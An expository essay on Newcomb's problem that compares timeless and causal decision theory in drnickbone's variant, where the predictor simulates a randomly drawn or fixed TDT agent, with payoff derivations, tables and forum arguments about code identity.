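# Timeless and causal decision theory when the predictor simulates a randomly drawn agent

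## The game, the two theories and the rule that decides each choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among acts whose results are uncertain. A player faces two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the player cannot see which. The player may one-box (take only Box B) or two-box (take both). Before the player arrived, a predictor with an almost perfect record forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in Box B if it expected the player to one-box and left the box empty otherwise.

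William Newcomb of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39 percent chose both boxes and 31 percent chose Box B alone. Two-boxers point out that the money is already in place, so taking Box A as well adds $1,000 whatever Box B holds. One-boxers point out that they leave with about $1 million, while two-boxers leave with about $1,000.

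In that story the predictor forecasts the choice of the person standing in front of the boxes. In 2012 drnickbone, a user of the online forum LessWrong, described a different game in a post called *Problematic Problems for TDT*. In this game the predictor simulates an agent running timeless decision theory (TDT) and fills Box B according to what that agent does. TDT was one of the forum's own theories, and its supporters hoped that it would do better than the older causal decision theory (CDT) wherever somebody else can read or predict an agent's code. In drnickbone's game, a CDT agent makes more money than a TDT agent. Some readers replied that anyone can make a theory look bad by writing its name into the rules, so drnickbone offered a version without the name in the discussion that followed.

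The predictor, whom experience has shown to be truthful, announces that before the player came in it drew one program at random from a stated distribution "over all full source-codes for decision theory agents". It then "simulated the result of presenting this exact problem to that agent". The predictor put the large sum in Box B if the simulated agent one-boxed and left Box B empty if it two-boxed. It put the small sum in Box A either way. The predictor does not reveal what the simulated agent decided, and asks the player to choose.

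Where the distribution should stand, drnickbone wrote only "(insert distribution)". The text is a template for a whole family of games, one for each sampling distribution, that is, each list of programs with the probabilities of their being the one simulated. It leaves the two sums open as well. Call them *a* for Box A and *b* for Box B, with the traditional $1,000 and $1,000,000 as the standard case. As a program, the game is short:

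```
def game(player, distribution, a, b):
    sim    = draw(distribution)        # pick one source code
    answer = sim(announcement)         # run it on this problem
    box_A  = a
    box_B  = b if answer == "one-box" else 0
    choice = player(announcement)      # now the real choice
    if choice == "one-box":
        return box_B
    return box_A + box_B
```

Here `announcement` is the text that the predictor reads out, including the distribution. Both boxes are filled before the program calls the player. No line uses the player's identity, unless someone includes the player in the distribution, and the predictor doesn't try to forecast the player's choice. If that choice is related to the contents of Box B, it is because the program in `sim` is related to the program in `player`.

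### What each theory maximises

A CDT agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. It lists the possible states of the world that its act cannot influence, gives each state *K* a probability, and picks the act *x* with the highest value of

Σ P(*K*) × payoff(*x*, *K*), summed over the states *K*.

The agent facing the boxes considers two such states, Box B full and Box B empty. The predictor has already acted, so the agent uses the same probabilities for both acts.

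Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the traditional rival to CDT, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* derives both theories from one equation by changing what can count as a state. CDT requires states to be causally independent of the act, while EDT requires them to be probabilistically independent of it. In Newcomb's problem, "Box B is full" can therefore be a state for CDT but not for EDT, because learning that someone one-boxed makes it more likely that the box is full.

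TDT keeps the causal approach but has a different idea of what a decision is. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, represents the decision as the output of an abstract computation, which may run in more than one place. The one-sentence version, in the forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, is to choose as though controlling that output. LessWrong's *timeless decision theory*, a reference page on the forum, describes the bookkeeping. The agent starts from an ordinary causal diagram and adds nodes for computations whose results it does not yet know, such as a long sum. Its own decision is one of these nodes. To evaluate an act *x*, the agent sets that node to *x*, follows the change through everything that depends on the node, and computes

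Σ P(*K*, with *D* set to *x*) × payoff(*x*, *K*), summed over the states *K*,

where *D* is the output of its decision computation on the input it has received. If the predictor ran that same computation earlier, the change reaches Box B.

Suppose someone enters 437 × 29 into two calculators, one in Lima and one in Oslo. No signal passes between them, yet anyone who reads 12,673 on the Lima display knows what the Oslo display shows. If a fault made the Lima calculator show 12,674, the Oslo display would stay the same, but if 437 × 29 actually equalled 12,674, both displays would show it. A CDT agent thinks about changing its choice as if it were the fault, which affects one display, while a TDT agent thinks about it as if it were a change in the product, which affects both.

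A simulated agent is *linked* to the player when its choice must match the player's because both run the same computation on the same input. The inputs must match because even identical calculators will show different results if one is given 437 × 28 and the other a problem with a different answer.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calls this relation subjunctive dependence. The same LessWrong page describes their theory as a successor to TDT. The theory keeps TDT's idea of setting the output of a computation but doesn't specify how an agent should treat what it has observed. That question hardly arises for a player who has heard only the announcement.

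A sum couldn't have come out differently, so it is odd to suppose that it did. One objection in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, a LessWrong thread that Gary Drescher opened, is that causal dependence between pieces of mathematics may not be a coherent notion. And if an agent did have a module that could detect such dependence, why not use it directly to solve decision problems? The objection also raises the question of whether someone who sees an automatic theorem prover report that a conjecture is true has learned this by mathematical reasoning or by observing a machine. This matters because TDT lets the agent use the first kind of knowledge, but not the second, to work out what depends on what.

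These look like real gaps in TDT as a general theory, but they matter less here, at least when the predictor draws a deterministic program identical to the player's and gives it identical input. The two choices then match as surely as the two displays do. We don't need a theory of mathematical dependence to see this, although near-copies are a harder case.

### The threshold

A general rule for the game follows from the definitions in a few lines, though drnickbone doesn't state one. For a given player, let *L*, the linked share, be the probability that the simulated agent is linked to the player, and let *O* be the probability that it is an unlinked agent that one-boxes. The simulated agent is an unlinked two-boxer with probability 1 − *L* − *O*.

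| Simulated agent | Probability | Box B if the player one-boxes | Box B if the player two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | *L* | *b* | 0 |
| Unlinked, one-boxes | *O* | *b* | *b* |
| Unlinked, two-boxes | 1 − *L* − *O* | 0 | 0 |

A TDT player takes the last two columns at face value. From one-boxing it expects (*L* + *O*)*b*. From two-boxing it expects *a* + *Ob*, since Box A is certain and only the unlinked one-boxers still fill Box B. Subtract the second from the first and *Lb* − *a* is left. So the TDT player one-boxes exactly when

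***L* > *a*/*b*,**

and with the usual sums *a*/*b* is 0.001. One chance in a thousand of a linked draw is the break-even point, and anything above it is enough.

The unlinked one-boxers do not affect which choice is better. Suppose *L* is 0.002. If *O* is zero, the TDT player expects $2,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking two. If *O* is 0.3, it expects $302,000 and $301,000. Taking one box is worth $1,000 more in both cases. The player can therefore choose by knowing only how likely a linked program is, without working out what the unlinked programs do.

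The threshold depends only on the ratio of the sums, so it can be anywhere between zero and one. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone noted that Box A could hold any amount up to a million dollars. With $900,000 in Box A, a TDT player leaves that box behind only if the linked share is above 0.9.

A commenter in the same thread imagined an agent that always makes the opposite choice to a traditional rationalist. The table doesn't cover a similar kind of program, which computes the player's own decision and does the opposite. If the predictor draws such a program, Box B is full when the player two-boxes and empty when the player one-boxes. If these programs have total probability *M*, the condition for one-boxing becomes *L* − *M* > *a*/*b*, which reduces to *L* > *a*/*b* when *M* is zero.

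The player cannot do better by randomising. If it one-boxes with probability *q*, so does every linked agent, and the player's expected payoff is (*qL* + *O*)*b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. This payoff is linear in *q*. It rises with *q* when *L* is above the threshold, so the best *q* is one, and falls when *L* is below it, so the best *q* is zero. At the threshold, every *q* does equally well.

Let *p* be the CDT player's probability that Box B is full. The player treats *p* as unaffected by its choice, so it expects *pb* from taking one box and *a* + *pb* from taking both. Taking both is better by *a* for every value of *p*, so the player two-boxes whatever the sampling distribution, provided it is sure that it is the player and not the simulated agent.

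These two calculations show how TDT can earn less than CDT. *L* and *O* are defined relative to the player, so the same program can count differently for different players. A simulated TDT agent that one-boxes belongs to *L* if the player runs the same TDT program, but to *O*, as an unlinked one-boxer, if the player runs CDT. If the distribution does not depend on the player, both players face the same chance of a full Box B, and a player who two-boxes also collects *a*. A TDT player above the threshold can therefore apply its rule correctly and still average $1,000 less than a CDT player. Two-boxing would not help, because by TDT's reckoning the linked agents would then two-box too and Box B would be full less often.

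### Does the simulation ever end?

The simulated agent faces "this exact problem", which includes a predictor who has already simulated an agent. That earlier agent seems to face such a predictor too, and so on without end. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* drew this conclusion about drnickbone's first version, arguing that a predictor who never lies, even to simulated agents, must have run infinitely many simulations. Another doubted that the English description was enough to guarantee a solution, and compared the problem to Gödel sentences, the self-referring statements behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem, where a logician has to build the self-reference explicitly before using it.

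The reply in that thread is that nobody tells the agent its own output in advance, so the simulation and the real choice can each run in finite time. The pseudocode supports this. The program passes a piece of text, `announcement`, to the simulated agent, waits for one answer, fills the boxes, then passes the same text to the player and waits for one more answer. Neither call contains another run of the game. The text refers to itself, but it doesn't need to contain a copy of itself to do so. The predictor also doesn't need to put money in the simulated boxes, because the agent chooses before it sees inside them and the simulation can stop there. The commenter who gave this reply also offered to settle the matter by writing a program for the predictor and the surroundings if someone supplied a program for the agent.

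The predictor in drnickbone's game doesn't reveal what the simulated agent chose, so it doesn't need to know the choice before running the simulation. If it had to announce the choice to every agent, including simulated ones, it would have to search for an announcement that the simulation would then make true. No such announcement exists for a program that chooses the opposite of whatever is announced.

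An agent can still cause the regress if it tries to decide by simulating the whole game, because the simulation may call a program just like the agent, which then starts its own simulation of the game. Neither theory requires this. A CDT agent only has to notice that *a* + *pb* is larger than *pb*. A TDT agent needs the linked share and the two sums, and it can establish a link by comparing source codes or by proof, without first finding out what the linked program will do. One commenter sketched TDT this way, as a program that searches through proofs about its payoff. However, a distribution over all source codes will include some programs that never answer, and drnickbone's wording does not cover them. The simplest fix is a time limit, after which the predictor treats a program that hasn't answered as a two-boxer.

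The predictor tells the simulated agent something that is literally false. The predictor says it ran a simulation "before you entered the room", but that simulation is the one the agent is in, and it hasn't finished. Newcomb's problem has the same flaw whenever the predictor works by simulation, since a simulated player hears that the boxes are already filled when they are not.

If the predictor may lie only to simulated agents, then, as a commenter objected, a player cannot rely on the announcement without already knowing that it is not simulated. If the predictor instead tells the simulated agent something different and true, the link between the two programs breaks because they have different inputs, as when the calculator in Oslo is given 437 × 28.

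A single text works if it is true for both the simulated agent and the player, and the thread contains two proposals for such a text. In the first, the predictor says that either it has already run the simulation, or the hearer is that simulation and the real choice will come later. In the second, it describes every role in the third person and adds that the hearer may or may not be one of the simulated agents. On this reading, "this exact problem" means a set of rules in which the predictor draws one program, runs it on this text, fills Box B according to its answer, then reads the text to the player and lets the player keep what it takes. The text is then true for both hearers but does not tell either one which of the two it is. A CDT agent that takes this uncertainty seriously can no longer treat the contents of Box B as beyond its influence.

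## The predictor simulates the player's own code

Ordinary Newcomb's problem is the case of drnickbone's template in which the predictor always simulates the player's own code. In the pseudocode, the line that draws a program becomes `sim = player`, so the predictor runs TDT for a TDT player and CDT for a CDT player.

The usual version of Newcomb's problem does not specify how the predictor makes its forecast. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". The predictor makes a replica of the player, puts it in a replica of the player's situation, and sees whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus. It could even run after the player has chosen, as long as the player's act has no effect on it.

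When the simulation runs the player's own code, the linked share *L* is 1 for any deterministic player. A TDT player therefore one-boxes, as its simulated copy already did, and leaves with $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both boxes, as its copy did, so Box B is empty and the player leaves with $1,000.

### A weaker predictor

Now suppose that the predictor simulates the player only with probability *e*, the own-code probability. The rest of the time it uses some other method that ignores who the player is. It might toss a coin, always fill Box B, or run some fixed program. Let *f* be the chance that this other method fills the box. Over many games the average winnings are:

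- one-boxer: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*fb*
- two-boxer: *a* + (1 − *e*)*fb*

When the predictor simulates the player, the one-boxer gets *b* and the two-boxer gets only *a*. In the other games the two find Box B full equally often. The terms containing *f* therefore cancel, and a one-boxing TDT player out-earns a CDT player by

***eb* − *a*.**

This is positive only if *e* is above *a*/*b*, which is 0.1 percent with the usual sums. Here are the averages when the other method is a fair coin:

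| *e* | One-boxer | Two-boxer | One-boxer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| 0.5 | $750,000 | $251,000 | $499,000 |
| 0.01 | $505,000 | $496,000 | $9,000 |
| 0.001 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |

A different method would change the middle columns but not the last one. When *e* is 0.5, one-boxing averages $1,000,000 and two-boxing $501,000 if the method always fills Box B, compared with $500,000 and $1,000 if it never does. One-boxing leads by $499,000 in both cases.

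This condition on *e* has the same form as the condition on *L* that decides what a TDT player does. If the other method is a coin toss, the two conditions are the same, because only the player's own code can be linked to the player. The TDT player then one-boxes exactly when that earns more, so it never earns less on average than the CDT player.

The two conditions are not equivalent if the other method sometimes runs a fixed TDT program. That program counts towards *L* for a TDT player with the same code, but not towards *e*, because the predictor would have run it for a CDT player as well. If *e* is 0.0004 and the other method runs the fixed program one time in a hundred, the TDT player's linked share is about 0.0104, roughly ten times the threshold, so it one-boxes. Its lead is $400 − $1,000, so it averages $600 less than the CDT player.

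*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. The predictor flips a coin. On tails, it simulates the player and fills Box B if the simulated player one-boxes. On heads, it fills the box with probability one half. A one-boxer finds the money after every tails and half of the heads, and so gets $750,000 on average. A two-boxer finds it only after half of the heads, and gets $251,000 on average including the contents of Box A. The difference is $499,000, which matches the formula for *e* = 0.5. The example also raises the question of whether the player should think it is the simulated agent, but these averages don't depend on the answer.

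The predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine *e*. A predictor could also be right 75 percent of the time by simulating the player in every game and reversing the answer in one game out of four. The averages are again $750,000 and $251,000. Each reversed answer cancels a faithful one, so the figure to put into the formula is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

Lewis reached the same threshold in 1979 from the predictor's reliability. He averaged its reliability for players who take the thousand and for players who decline it. Declining has the higher evidential expected value when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the thousand to the million. If value is measured in money, that is 0.5005, which Lewis called "not a very high standard of reliability". The predictor that mixes simulation with another method is right about one-boxers with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*f* and about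 two-boxers with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). These average to (1 + *e*)/2, so Lewis's condition reduces to *e* > *r*.

Yudkowsky argues that CDT calculates the wrong expected utilities if other agents' treatment of us depends on our dispositions at all, even to a degree of 0.0001. In the two-box game, a dependence that small would change nobody's winnings, because it would make one-boxing worth only an extra $100 from Box B, and both theories would still prefer the $1,000 in Box A. The dependence could matter where choices come in degrees, like how much money to put into each of several projects, because a small error in the calculation then shifts the choice slightly.

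### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

One-boxers and two-boxers agree on this arithmetic but disagree about what it proves. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) reports that one-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart.

Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. When they chose, "there were no millions to be had". He took his moral from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), an early statement of causal decision theory. The moral is that irrational people will get rich if somebody predicts behaviour well and "rewards predicted irrationality richly". Lewis preferred to say "pre-rewarded", since two-boxers don't believe the choice causes the money to be there.

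On this view, the two players were offered different amounts. With a perfect predictor, the one-boxer was offered $1,001,000 and left $1,000 of it behind, while the two-boxer was offered only $1,000 and took it all. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe protests to her one-boxing rival that "you had more money in front of you".

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe the causal reply as a complaint about reference classes. Among people who walk into a room with the same amount of money in it, two-boxers do better. We can see this by sending 1,000 players of each kind to the 75 percent predictor, with results exactly in proportion:

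| | One-boxers | Each gets | Two-boxers | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box B full | 750 | $1,000,000 | 250 | $1,001,000 |
| Box B empty | 250 | $0 | 750 | $1,000 |
| Average | | $750,000 | | $251,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 ahead in each of the first two rows, but one-boxers are $499,000 ahead on average because many more of them find Box B full. If the predictor is perfect, no two-boxer ever finds a full box and no one-boxer ever finds an empty one, so nobody can make the row-by-row comparison from the record of past games. The causal theorist then has to rely on a claim about what a player would have received by choosing differently, which proponents of TDT dispute.

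Under CDT, the contents of Box B are part of the situation the player faces, while under TDT they are partly a result of the player's decision, at least when the predictor has run the player's own computation. The earnings can't settle this disagreement, because we need to resolve it before we know whether to compare the rows or the averages.

Lewis didn't expect his reply to persuade a one-boxer. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined that the predictor switches to leaving the million only for players it expects to make the irrational choice by the evidential standard, and that the players know about the new policy.

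Suppose that two-boxing is the irrational choice. A player who two-boxes can then expect the million and a player who one-boxes can't, so two-boxing is much better news and therefore rational by the evidential standard. The same contradiction follows if we suppose that one-boxing is irrational. A tie doesn't work either, because then neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. The new game is therefore impossible, and an evidential one-boxer can consistently deny that the irrational choice ever brings riches that the player could have expected. Lewis regretfully called the result "a standoff".

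### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Yudkowsky objects to a different part of the causal reply. He argues that the predictor considers only the agent's choice, not whether the agent is rational. If an agent always picks the alphabetically first option, and that option is one-boxing, the agent finds the million just as a careful reasoner does.

He contrasts this with a predictor that hates the followers of some theory Q and leaves Box B empty for all of them. Nobody's choice affects Box B in that game, so everybody takes both boxes, and Q's followers have a good excuse for being poor. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't have this excuse, because any agent that one-boxes does well, and the CDT agent knows this in advance.

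Yudkowsky calls a problem decision-determined if its rules depend on nothing about the agent except what it chooses in decisions it really faces. The game with the weaker predictor qualifies when the other method is, say, a coin toss, because the predictor either uses the player's simulated answer or ignores the player. Yudkowsky points out that Nozick's original version doesn't qualify. In a footnote, Nozick had the predictor leave Box B empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin, even if the toss would lead that player to one-box.

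A causal theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. Yudkowsky quotes a passage from a 1999 book by the philosopher James Joyce in which Rachel, a two-boxer, admits that she would like to be the type of person who refuses the thousand, as Irene does. According to Joyce, Rachel wishes she had Irene's options but doesn't endorse Irene's choice. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel only needs to one-box to be Irene's type. A CDT agent that cared only about money and considered the game before the predictor acted would rewrite its own code to one-box, for ordinary causal reasons. He calls CDT reflectively inconsistent because an agent using it would choose to replace it, but he doesn't claim to have shown that CDT is irrational.

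This seems a good answer to the charge that the predictor aims to reward irrationality, but it is a weaker argument for leaving Box A behind once the boxes are filled. The CDT agent can agree that changing its code before the prediction would have earned it more money, and still deny that one-boxing will earn it more now.

Yudkowsky uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker to show that someone might treat people according to their predicted choices for reasons other than making trouble for decision theorists. The hitchhiker is stranded in a desert and can't lie convincingly. A driver, who is completely selfish and has no opinion about anyone's rationality, can rescue the hitchhiker at a cost of $20 in food and fuel, but will do so only when expecting to get $100 at the end of the trip. An agent who wouldn't pay once safely home therefore stays in the desert.

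Gibbard and Harper had a harder case for one-boxers, which Yudkowsky also quotes. The player sees what is in Box B before deciding whether to take the $1,000. In their story, 1 percent of a million subjects find $1 million in Box B, and only 100 of those 10,000 people also take the $1,000. Almost everyone who gets rich therefore refuses the $1,000, although CDT and EDT both recommend taking it because the million is already certain. If being rich were proof of having chosen well, these players would be right to refuse, a conclusion Gibbard and Harper thought absurd.

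The riches argument now counts against EDT too, which is awkward for evidential theorists who use it. Yudkowsky accepts the supposedly absurd conclusion. He says that anyone who could make a binding resolution beforehand would resolve to leave the thousand, and that we have no reason to prefer the policy that earns less just because a decision looks foolish to people who hold another theory.

Isaacs and Levinstein give a more recent example in which the argument counts against EDT. Captors toss a coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. John goes through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green, with a 90 percent chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 10 percent chance if it landed heads. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John knows that he'll decide the same way each time he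 sees red. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90 percent chance of torture. If he does, the red light may be the result of an earlier payment, so he assigns a lower chance to torture. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, provided that he minds torture much more than losing a dollar or two. But paying doesn't change his chance of being tortured, which depends only on the coin. It only makes him more likely to see red and makes each red light weaker evidence that he'll be tortured.

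CDT recommends that John keep his money, and so does functional decision theory, TDT's successor, because the output of John's decision procedure has no influence on the coin. According to functional decision theory, that output does influence the prediction in Newcomb's problem, so the theory recommends one-boxing without treating good news as valuable in itself. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that a causal theorist who objects has to dispute the theory's verdicts or its account of what would happen if the procedure gave a different output. TDT's one-boxing rests on the same idea, that the procedure's output influences the prediction. But following that idea doesn't guarantee that a player ends up richer, and in the games of *Problematic Problems for TDT* the CDT players end up richer than the TDT players.

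## The predictor always simulates a TDT agent

In Problem 1 of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which drnickbone posted in May 2012, the predictor simulates a TDT agent whoever the player is. There is no random draw, so the line of pseudocode that draws a program becomes `sim = TDT`. The predictor tells the player that it simulates a TDT agent, and it fills the boxes with the usual sums by the usual rule.

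For a TDT player, this case is equivalent to Newcomb's problem. The player can prove that the simulated agent's choice matches its own, so the linked share *L* is 1, and the player one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

The simulated agent went through the same reasoning and one-boxed too, so Box B is full for every player. A CDT player takes both boxes, as always, and leaves with $1,001,000.

As drnickbone pointed out, an EDT player one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but takes both boxes here. It can follow the TDT agent's reasoning and conclude that Box B is full, so its own choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the box. This only works if the EDT player is confident about what the TDT agent did. If it were unsure, and thought that its own one-boxing raised the chance of a full Box B by more than a tenth of a percentage point, it would take only Box B.

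### Raising the sum in Box A

A lead of $1,000 on a million is small, but with more money in Box A a CDT player could win up to twice as much as a TDT player, as drnickbone pointed out. With *L* at 1, a TDT player one-boxes whenever *a* is less than *b*. It gets *b* and the CDT player gets *a* + *b*, so the whole of Box A is CDT's lead:

| Box A | TDT player gets | CDT player gets | CDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
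| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| $999,999 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,999 | $999,999 |
| $1,000,001 | $1,000,001 | $1,000,001 | $0 |

In the last row, Box A holds more than Box B can, so a TDT player takes both boxes. The simulated agent does the same, which leaves Box B empty for every player. Adding two dollars to Box A therefore costs the CDT player almost a million. CDT does better than TDT only when the simulated TDT agent leaves Box A behind.

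### Why can't the TDT player take both boxes?

When a TDT player walks in, there is $1,001,000 in the room. One commenter thought the player could clearly now take all of it. The reply was that the simulated agent faced the same problem, so if TDT agents took both boxes here, the simulated one would have done so too, and the player would find only $1,000.

Another commenter argued that the player and the simulated agent face different problems, and that TDT is free to choose differently in each. The commenter illustrated this by rewording the announcement so that the predictor had simulated a TDT agent facing the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A TDT player should take both boxes in the reworded game, because the player and the simulated agent heard different announcements and the linked share is therefore 0. In Problem 1, both hear the same announcement. The simulated agent never gets to spend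 its winnings, but it can't tell this when it chooses, so the difference doesn't help the player.

Lewis said that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem never had a choice about the million. A TDT player can say something similar about the $1,001,000 here. But CDT players always leave richer than TDT players, so a one-boxer who relies on the riches argument in Newcomb's problem needs to explain why it doesn't count here.

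### Rewriting itself as CDT

Drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent that expected to face Problem 1 would want to rewrite itself as a CDT agent first. That would be a problem for TDT, since Yudkowsky criticized CDT because its agents would choose to replace it.

A commenter replied that the simulated agent would rewrite itself as well. It would then two-box, Box B would be empty, and the player would get $1,000.

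This reply assumes that the simulated agent can also rewrite itself. Suppose instead that the player hears about the game a day early and knows that the predictor will simulate a TDT agent that had no warning. If the player turns itself into a CDT agent overnight, it will get $1,001,000. But it would get the same amount by remaining a TDT agent. It remembers a warning that the simulated agent never had, so it knows that it isn't in the simulated agent's position and can take both boxes. Rewriting itself is therefore harmful if the simulated agent would do it too, and unnecessary otherwise.

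A player could still benefit from rewriting its code as a disguise in games where other agents read that code before deciding how to treat the player. In Problem 1, the predictor never looks at the player's code, so a disguise would not help.

Someone who doesn't run TDT and has to pick a program to send into Problem 1 should send CDT or any other program that takes both boxes, because their decision has no link to the simulation. A TDT agent can't benefit from the same advice, because the simulated agent would follow it too.

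### A game that really does discriminate

For contrast, drnickbone described a plainly rigged game called Discrimination, much like Yudkowsky's example of the predictor that hates the followers of theory Q. Here the theory is TDT, and the predictor leaves Box B empty for players who run it and puts in $1,000,000 for everyone else. In code, the rule for Box B would be

```
box_B = 0 if runs_TDT(player) else b
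```

Problem 1 has no line like this. Here is what each player can get from each choice, using TDT's own reckoning for the TDT player:

| | TDT, one box | TDT, both boxes | CDT, one box | CDT, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Problem 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In Discrimination, a TDT player ends up a million dollars behind even though it takes both boxes. In Problem 1, it can get the million, and it falls behind by only the amount in Box A.

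Suppose a CDT agent replaces the TDT agent after the predictor has filled the boxes. In Problem 1, the CDT agent finds $1,001,000, the same amount it would have found in a game of its own. In Discrimination, it finds $1,000, and the predictor would have to change the contents of Box B to follow its own rule. drnickbone called Problem 1 at least as fair as Newcomb's problem because every player finds the same money in the boxes.

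One commenter thought that Problem 1 was the same trick "a little bit hidden". In this description, the predictor gives TDT players boxes whose contents depend on their choice, so they can't get both sums, and gives everyone else two full boxes. The description also fits the rules if we accept TDT's view of what depends on what. Whether this makes the game unfair depends on the definition of fairness, which is still disputed.

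### TDT-prime

The same commenter imagined an agent called TDT-prime, identical to TDT except for some detail that ought not to matter. Because of this detail, the predictor doesn't recognise it as a duplicate. The commenter said that TDT-prime would take both boxes and win.

Whether the predictor recognises TDT-prime is beside the point, since the predictor in Problem 1 never compares anyone with anything. As another commenter replied, what matters is whether TDT-prime regards itself as the same as the simulated agent. Suppose that the predictor publishes the full code of the program it simulated. TDT-prime can then reason like this:

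1. The published program differs from mine, so I am not the simulated agent.
2. The simulated agent compared the published program with its own code and found no difference. It had to treat its choice as linked, so it one-boxed.
3. Box B is therefore full, and my taking both boxes doesn't change what the simulated agent did.

TDT-prime takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, the same as a CDT player.

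One commenter doubted that a meaningless detail could be worth $1,000, and gave the example of a program that works just like TDT but first converts every dollar amount into yen. This program could still prove that it was equivalent to the simulated one, so it couldn't safely take both boxes. Another example was a program that behaves differently from TDT only when a walrus is nearby, and so makes the same choice as TDT in a room without one.

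These examples are right about programs that ignore the difference. If neither program lets its choice depend on the yen conversion, the two give the same answer, and the one with the conversion has to one-box. The detail is only useful to a program that looks at it and acts on it. A commenter suggested that a TDT agent should first settle on a strategy, which could include a comparison of the two codes, and only then work out how many boxes to take. For Problem 1, the strategy would be

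```
def choose(own_code, simulated_code):
    if own_code == simulated_code:
        return "one-box"
    return "two-box"
```

TDT and TDT-prime can both follow this strategy. They run the same calculation, but each takes its own code as an input, and their code differs. So their answers can differ without violating TDT's rule.

This works only if TDT-prime knows that its code differs from the simulated agent's. In the original wording, the predictor says only that it simulated an agent running TDT, so TDT-prime has no code to compare with its own, and the simulated program might be an exact match. With the usual sums, a probability of an exact match above one in a thousand makes one-boxing the better choice, even if no other program is linked to TDT-prime. A predictor who names only a distribution over programs can hide the exact code in much the same way.

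### Alice and Bob

Another commenter made the example more concrete with two TDT programs, Alice and Bob. They are identical except for a code comment containing the program's name, which the computer skips when it runs the program. Each program can read its own source code.

The predictor announces that it simulated Alice. If Alice is the player, it finds that the simulated program matches its own code, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. If Bob is the player, it hears the same announcement but finds that Alice's code differs from its own. Bob concludes that the simulated Alice one-boxed, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

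If Bob can treat Alice as a different program whenever this is profitable, we might expect the two of them to cheat each other in other games. The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without being able to make a binding agreement. Suppose that a player who cooperates causes the other to receive $3, while a player who defects receives $1 itself:

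| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | $3 each | Alice $0, Bob $4 |
| Alice defects | Alice $4, Bob $0 | $1 each |

Each player gets $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect.

Alice and Bob read each other's code, and each sees a program identical to itself except for a comment. If each describes its situation as "I am playing a program that is identical to me apart from a comment", both have the same input and their choices are linked. They can get either $3 each or $1 each, so they cooperate.

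A sceptic in the thread objected that Bob reads the same code in both games, so Alice either is or isn't functionally identical to him, and his answer shouldn't depend on which one gives the better outcome. The reply was that Bob should instead ask whether his choice in his problem is logically connected to Alice's choice in hers, since two identical agents may choose differently if they face different problems.

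The two problems differ in who looks at whom. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob looks at Alice, who looks at Bob, who looks at Alice, and so on. Swapping the names barely changes this chain. In Problem 1, Bob looks at Alice, who looks at Alice, who looks at Alice. The simulated Alice finds a perfect match and Bob doesn't, so they have different information. This argument eventually persuaded the sceptic.

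The payoffs also differ, because each program's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma affects what the other receives, while in Problem 1 the simulated Alice's choice affects what Bob receives but Bob's choice doesn't affect what Alice receives. If Bob used the comment as a reason to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice would have the same reason, and each would get $1. A rule such as "the program whose name comes first in the alphabet defects" would suit Alice, but Bob would have no reason to cooperate under it.

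The argument also raised the question of whether an agent that pays attention to comments is still running TDT. The commenter who invented Alice and Bob proposed separate names for the two designs, TDT1 for agents that ignore such differences and TDT2 for agents that can use them. When the predictor simulates the Alice version of whichever design is playing, the results are:

| | Alice gets | Bob gets |
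|---|---|---|
| TDT1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| TDT2 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

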